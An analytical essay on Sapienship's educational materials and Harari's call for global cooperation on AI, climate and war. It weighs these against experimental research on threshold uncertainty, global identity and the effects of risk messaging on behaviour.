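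Cooperation should fail when the range is too wide for one more chip to be worth buying. One of the more expensive chips costs its buyer €1 and returns €0.05, a net loss of €0.95. If the range is R chips wide and the group's total is within it, one more chip cuts the chance of losing €15 by 1/R, which is worth €15/R to the buyer. The chip is worth buying only if 15/R is at least 0.95, so R can be at most about 15.8. Cooperation should therefore succeed with a range of 145 to 155 but fail with a range of 140 to 160. The students behaved much as predicted.

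| Threshold | Did the groups avoid the loss? | Players who gave at least what they had pledged |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | 8 of 10 did | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 were certain to; the other 6 had at least a 30% chance | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | None did | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | None did | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 1 of 10 had a 7% chance; the others had none | 18% |

The last column matters for Harari's hopes about trust because it shows that changing the incentives was enough to change how trustworthy the students were. They came from the same university and played the same game, but nearly all of them kept their word in one version and fewer than a fifth did in another.

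The same two economists had found in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012) that doubt about how bad the catastrophe would be made no such difference, and that only doubt about the location of the threshold did. If that holds outside the laboratory, more alarming descriptions of a disaster won't do much for cooperation once people accept that it would be terrible, but better measurements of the threshold might.

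A newer experiment suggests the pattern is less consistent. In *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, Hurlstone, White and Newell had 750 people play in groups of five over ten rounds. When the threshold averaged 100 tokens, half of what a group owned, uncertainty about its location made no significant difference to contributions. Uncertainty reduced contributions only when the average was 150. Some groups were warned halfway through that the threshold was nearer than they had thought and its location less uncertain. They gave more than unwarned groups, but perhaps not enough to avoid the threshold.

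None of these players was a government, and climate change probably involves several tipping points as well as a great deal of gradual damage. Still, the experiments suggest one reason why Harari's three challenges have fared so differently. Everybody can tell whether a country has used a nuclear weapon, but scientists can give only rough ranges for the temperatures at which ice sheets might collapse. With AI, experts don't agree on which ability would mark the danger point, so a treaty would probably have to set and enforce a measurable limit, such as one on the computing power used to train a model.

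### Loyalty to the whole world

Harari thinks that loyalty to humankind would make all this easier, and Sapienship hopes to build trust by telling a story that everyone can share. *Global Social Identity and Global Cooperation* (Buchan and colleagues, 2011) provides the best-known evidence. It found that people who identified more with the world as a whole gave more to a global fund, even after the researchers accounted for what people expected others to give.

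*Global social identity predicts cooperation at local, national, and global levels* (Grimalda, Buchan and Brewer, 2023) describes the experiment. The researchers recruited about 200 adults in each of six countries: the United States, Italy, Russia, Argentina, South Africa and Iran. Each person divided ten tokens between a personal account, a local fund and a world fund. The researchers doubled the money in the local fund and split it among four neighbours. They tripled the money in the world fund and split it among twelve people, eight of them abroad. A token given to the world fund returned only a quarter of a token to the giver, but if everyone had given all their tokens to it, each would have received thirty tokens instead of keeping ten.

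People at the top of the scale for global identity gave 1.77 tokens more to the world fund than people at the bottom. That is a fair amount out of ten, but it compares the two extremes, and a lesson or video would presumably move someone only a little way along the scale. In Russia there was no significant relationship. *Local Reasons to Give Globally*, a study in two countries, found a similar link, but its model accounted for only about 6% of the differences in what people gave, even with country and income included.

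It also isn't clear whether identifying with the world makes people more generous. The researchers asked about identity after the game and didn't try to change it. Generous people may already feel closer to strangers, or people who had just given money away may have described themselves in a way that matched what they had done. In *Social identity mediates the positive effect of globalization on individual cooperation* (2018), Grimalda and colleagues found that people with more international connections identified more with the world. Foreign friends, travel or work could explain that, and none of them requires a shared story.

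The results clearly favour Harari on one point, because people with a strong global identity also gave more to their own town and country, so they weren't neglecting their neighbours in favour of humanity. A strong national identity made no significant difference to what people gave to the world fund. But those who identified most with their nation gave less to their local fund, other things being equal, which is surprising if nationalism is mainly love of one's compatriots.

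Harari answers those who find global loyalty unrealistic by arguing that national loyalty was once just as unnatural. Nationalism taught people to care about 100 million strangers, he writes in The Economist, so extending that care to 8 billion is "a far less daunting task". But nations had schools, taxes and armies to help build loyalty, and usually a foreign enemy. Harari presents the three challenges as humanity's common enemies, yet a year earlier he had admitted that global warming is a vague and protracted menace that nationalists find easy to put off. In all six countries in the experiment, people identified less with the world than with their nation. Those who identified most strongly with the world overestimated how much others would give to the world fund, a mistake that would be risky in an arms race.

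Pilgrim, Stewart and Raihani (2025), in *Social identity and cooperation co-evolve in a multilevel public goods game*, followed 171 groups of six people, each split into two local teams of three, over twenty rounds. When players could invest only in the whole group, they did so 68% of the time. When they could also invest in their own team for the same reward, the figure fell to 45%, although the players were no more selfish overall. Increasing the reward for global cooperation by a quarter raised it to 61%. Players who felt closer to the whole group than to their own team were more likely to invest in the whole group in the first round. People also came to identify more with a group after it had succeeded.

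This suggests starting with agreements small enough to work and letting a wider loyalty develop from them. Harari's own history of how tribes became nations supports this order more than it supports his call for a new global identity, because in that history the wider loyalty grew out of the work of controlling a river.

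## How the lessons and explainers present the challenges

Sapienship hopes that a story about the whole species will build trust, and that cooperation on AI, the climate and war will follow. It tells this story mostly through educational material, much of it free.

Sapienship Lab is for teachers, parents, high-school students and adults who want to keep learning. Its main product is the "conversation starter", a short science-based piece with a group activity. The site also has videos, quizzes, podcast episodes and a lexicon of brief definitions. Its topics include technology, climate, history, evolution, personal agency and the future of relationships. In his interview with LabXchange, Nadav Neuman, the head of education, recommends opening a class with the activities, which could lead into a debate, a creative project or a lesson combining biology, history and ethics.

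The format is sensible for busy teachers, who can try an activity without giving up a week of the syllabus. However, a short opener is better at raising a question than answering it. It can get a class arguing about whether an algorithm should decide who gets a loan, but it can hardly explain why countries that all want a treaty may still fail to get one, which is the harder part of Harari's case.

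Jim Clarke, the researcher who compared the three challenges to swords of Damocles, said on the Art of Problem Solving podcast that people need to be aware, before it happens, that technology could erode human agency. On climate, he suggested that students act as researchers and record how the changes have affected them. He thinks every student should develop adaptability and resilience.

That is good advice for someone whose job may disappear, like the truck driver in Harari's Davos speech. It is much less relevant to the dangers the swords represent. A class of fifteen-year-olds can't escape them by leaving the table, as Damocles begged to do, and being resilient won't make a nuclear war less likely. Neuman's stated goal, that students see themselves as "active participants in shaping our shared future", is closer to the company's mission.

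### A lesson that arrives at AI

The *Unstoppable Us* books show how this material can work in a classroom. Sapienship produces the series, according to The Bookseller's *Harari to publish extraordinary debut middle grade book with PRH*, but the publisher, Random House Children's Books, provides the accompanying lessons. Its *Unstoppable Us Volume 1 Educators' Guide* (2024), written by American social studies teacher Gena Roisum, includes a discussion that ends with AI.

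Roisum starts from Harari's claim that humans are the only animals that can invent and believe in myths. The teacher asks students for examples of "shared stories" in their own lives and can suggest money, supporting a sports team or belonging to a nation. The students discuss how people together create, maintain and benefit from these stories. Each student then lists three fundamental parts of their life that are shared stories, chooses one, and explains what it means to them and how it affects their experience of the world.

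In the next exercise, "Future Narratives", students describe one way that humans could work together to make new realities, thinking about technologies such as virtual reality, social media and AI. They consider how these technologies will change the way people experience the world and deal with one another. They can write their ideas in a journal, or think alone, talk to a partner and then share with the class.

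A student might answer that AI translation will let schools in Kenya and Japan hold lessons together. That is a good answer, and it completes the exercise without the student encountering any of Harari's warnings. To introduce them, a teacher would have to ask further questions, such as who would own the translation system and what else the owner might do with the conversations. The gentler version may well be right for ten-year-olds, but it is a lesson about imagination that uses AI as one of three examples.

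Roisum's exercise on shared stories has no step that separates things that depend on people's beliefs from things that don't. A banknote has value because people expect others to accept it, but an ice sheet melts whatever anyone believes. Students who miss this difference could think that climate change is just another story.

Her writing task about blue whales is a better introduction to a global problem. Students imagine they are living in the late 1960s, when blue whales were close to extinction, and write a letter asking Congress to protect them. Alternatively, they can write to a state representative about a current problem. Either way, they have to make a specific request to someone with the power to grant it. The history also suits Harari's argument about cooperation. Whaling countries agreed in the 1960s to stop hunting blue whales, but Soviet fleets secretly kept killing them, so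 a teacher could move from the letter to the problem of catching countries that cheat.

Random House Children's Books' *Unstoppable Us Vol 3 Educators Guide* (2026), also by Roisum, covers war. She asks students why wars happen, why people tell so many stories about war and so few about peacetime, and how to decide who was good or bad when Rome fought Carthage. These are useful questions for children who know war mostly from films and games. But nuclear weapons don't come up, and AI appears only in a link to another organisation's lesson on the ethics of using it in class.

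This is partly because the books tell history in order. Volume 2 goes from the Agricultural Revolution to prehistoric Egypt, according to Penguin Random House's *Unstoppable Us Series*, and volume 3 covers ancient and medieval empires. Sapienship says the four planned volumes will run from the first humans to AI. A child who read the first book at ten, when it came out in October 2022, was thirteen by the time of Penguin Random House South Africa's *Unstoppable Us Volume 3* (2026), and the story still hadn't reached the modern world. Older readers have the comic-book version of *Sapiens*, which Clarke also recommends for teaching. Penguin's *Sapiens A Graphic History, Volume 4* brings the story up to the present and raises the possibility that a new form of intelligence could surpass humanity.

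### Aliens, talking plants and moon sand

Sapienship's audio series *Screen Lock* (2023) presents the threats through eight science fiction stories, released between January and March that year. Clarke was the main writer of five, and Neuman wrote two and edited the series. Sapienship Lab has transcripts of the stories, with reflections that connect them to reality.

Most of the stories begin with an invention that changes ordinary life. In one story, a woman's bionic eyes start to fail because of a hardware fault. In another, a bored teenager lives in a civilisation that has to work at night because the outdoors has become toxic. In three linked episodes, a device lets people understand plants. Some listeners weep in gardens, others sabotage logging equipment, and society eventually gives up electricity to stop the listening. No episode summary includes a war between countries or a superintelligence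 taking control.

"Executive Decision", the last episode, comes closest to Harari's political argument. Sand from the moon could avert a climate catastrophe, but the world's governments can't agree on mining it, so a trillionaire goes ahead and addresses the people of Earth from the moon. This reverses the usual collective action problem, because one person can afford to act for everybody, with or without their consent. The economist Martin Weitzman called this the "free-driver" problem. It is a real concern with plans to cool the planet, because a single country could probably afford to put reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. A class debating whether the trillionaire is a hero would need to consider who has the right to decide for the whole world.

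Sapienship's explainer *AI – The Alien Among Us* presents recent AI research alongside the history of human intelligence, scientific discovery and global cooperation. This historical approach may help readers who find the technology itself daunting.

The word "alien" is useful because it discourages people from assuming that a machine that talks like them also thinks like them. But it is also misleading, because nobody on Earth would be to blame if aliens arrived, and people would naturally discuss how to prepare for them. Companies are building AI, with investors' money and under laws that governments can change. A teacher using the explainer would do well to ask students who is responsible for AI's arrival.

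### Why so much of it is about evolution

When LabXchange asked Neuman which content made the company proudest, he named the detective game based on the *Unstoppable Us* books, a video on the evolution of mathematics and the human brain, and *Screen Lock*. Two of the three are about evolution. In the *Unstoppable Us Detective Game* on LabXchange, children in grades 4 to 7 help Professor Darwina escape from her laboratory by solving puzzles about DNA, embryos and the evolutionary tree. The game takes 45 to 90 minutes and comes with a quiz and a teaching guide. LabXchange lists its topics, from base pairs to palaeontology, and none of the three challenges is among them.

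The reason for this is probably practical. Evolution is already on the science syllabus, so a teacher can use the game without justifying it, and few schools have a place for superintelligence in the grade 5 syllabus. Neuman said in December 2025 that the company planned more games and activities on AI, war and peace, and the climate.

The company also has a reason of principle, the belief that a common history should make people trust one another. Neuman says scientific thinking can build "empathy, trust, and awe" and help people look beyond borders. Clarke calls the history of the species "a story that we all own". The implied argument is that people who learn that all humans have common ancestors will see foreigners as less foreign and cooperate more readily against common dangers.

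The first step is true, and research on global identity gives limited support to the last. A lesson has to achieve the middle step, and a little evidence supports it. In *Living in a Genetic World*, published in 2016, Sasha Kimel and colleagues ran four experiments on the conflict between Jews and Arabs. They gave some participants information stressing the genetic similarities between the two groups and others information stressing the differences. Participants who read about similarities tended to be less hostile than those who read about differences, including in how aggressively they behaved and which policies on the conflict they supported.

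That is encouraging for a company that also supports Israeli–Palestinian peacebuilding. But those participants learned that they were related to a specific group they were in conflict with, which is a more pointed message than a puzzle about embryos gives. The effect may also fade, and people who fight civil wars usually know that they share ancestors.

### Does it work?

Nobody appears to have published an evaluation of Sapienship's lessons or an independent review of the Lab, and there are few usage figures. Share My Lesson's *Unstoppable Us* (2022), a page on a site where teachers exchange materials, lists 491 downloads of the volume 1 guide and no user reviews. The publisher also distributes the guide, so the true total is higher, but downloads don't show whether anyone taught the lesson.

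Sapienship could run a basic test fairly cheaply by recruiting forty classes and giving a randomly chosen half of them a month of conversation starters while the rest have their usual lessons. Some weeks later, all the students could play the token game from the global identity research. If the first group gave no more to the world fund than the second, the company would have reason to doubt that its story was building the kind of trust it wants.

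Until somebody does this, the best evidence comes from research on other messages and courses. A common objection to warnings like Harari's is that talk of AI destroying humanity distracts people from the harm it does now, such as biased decisions. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In three online experiments, they showed 10,800 participants news headlines about catastrophic risks from AI, its immediate effects on society or its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about present harms. Throughout the experiments, participants worried much more about present harms than about catastrophe.

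This is good news for Sapienship, but reading a few headlines takes only a minute and doesn't displace anything else. School hours are limited, so a lesson on superintelligence could still replace one on biased algorithms, even if it didn't make students care less about bias.

Making people concerned is also easier than getting them to act. In a 2024 study of climate messages, Madalina Vlasceanu and colleagues tested eleven short interventions on 59,440 people in 63 countries. Material designed to provoke negative emotions raised people's willingness to share climate information the most, by about 12%. None of the eleven increased the effort people put into a tedious task that paid for real trees, and several reduced it. If lessons have similar effects, frightening stories would be good at starting conversations, which is what the Lab says its material is for, but poor at getting people to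 do anything more demanding.

Longer teaching may work better. Danielle Lawson and colleagues tested a climate course with 238 middle-school students and 292 parents in North Carolina. The course used local wildlife and outdoor projects, and had each child interview a parent. Parents of children who took it became more concerned about climate change than parents in a comparison group, with the strongest effect among fathers and conservatives. This supports Sapienship's hope that children will continue the conversation at home, although the study measured concern and the interview gave children a reason to start talking.

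The most striking result on whether teaching changes what people do comes from a university course in California. Eugene Cordero, Diana Centeno and Anne Marie Todd surveyed its graduates at least five years later, and estimated that decisions the graduates linked to the course, such as which car to buy, had cut their emissions by an average of 2.86 tons of carbon dioxide a year each. The graduates reported their own behaviour, and people who choose such a course may already care about the climate, so the real effect could be much smaller. The course was also intensive and lasted a year, while a conversation starter is a short activity before the main lesson.
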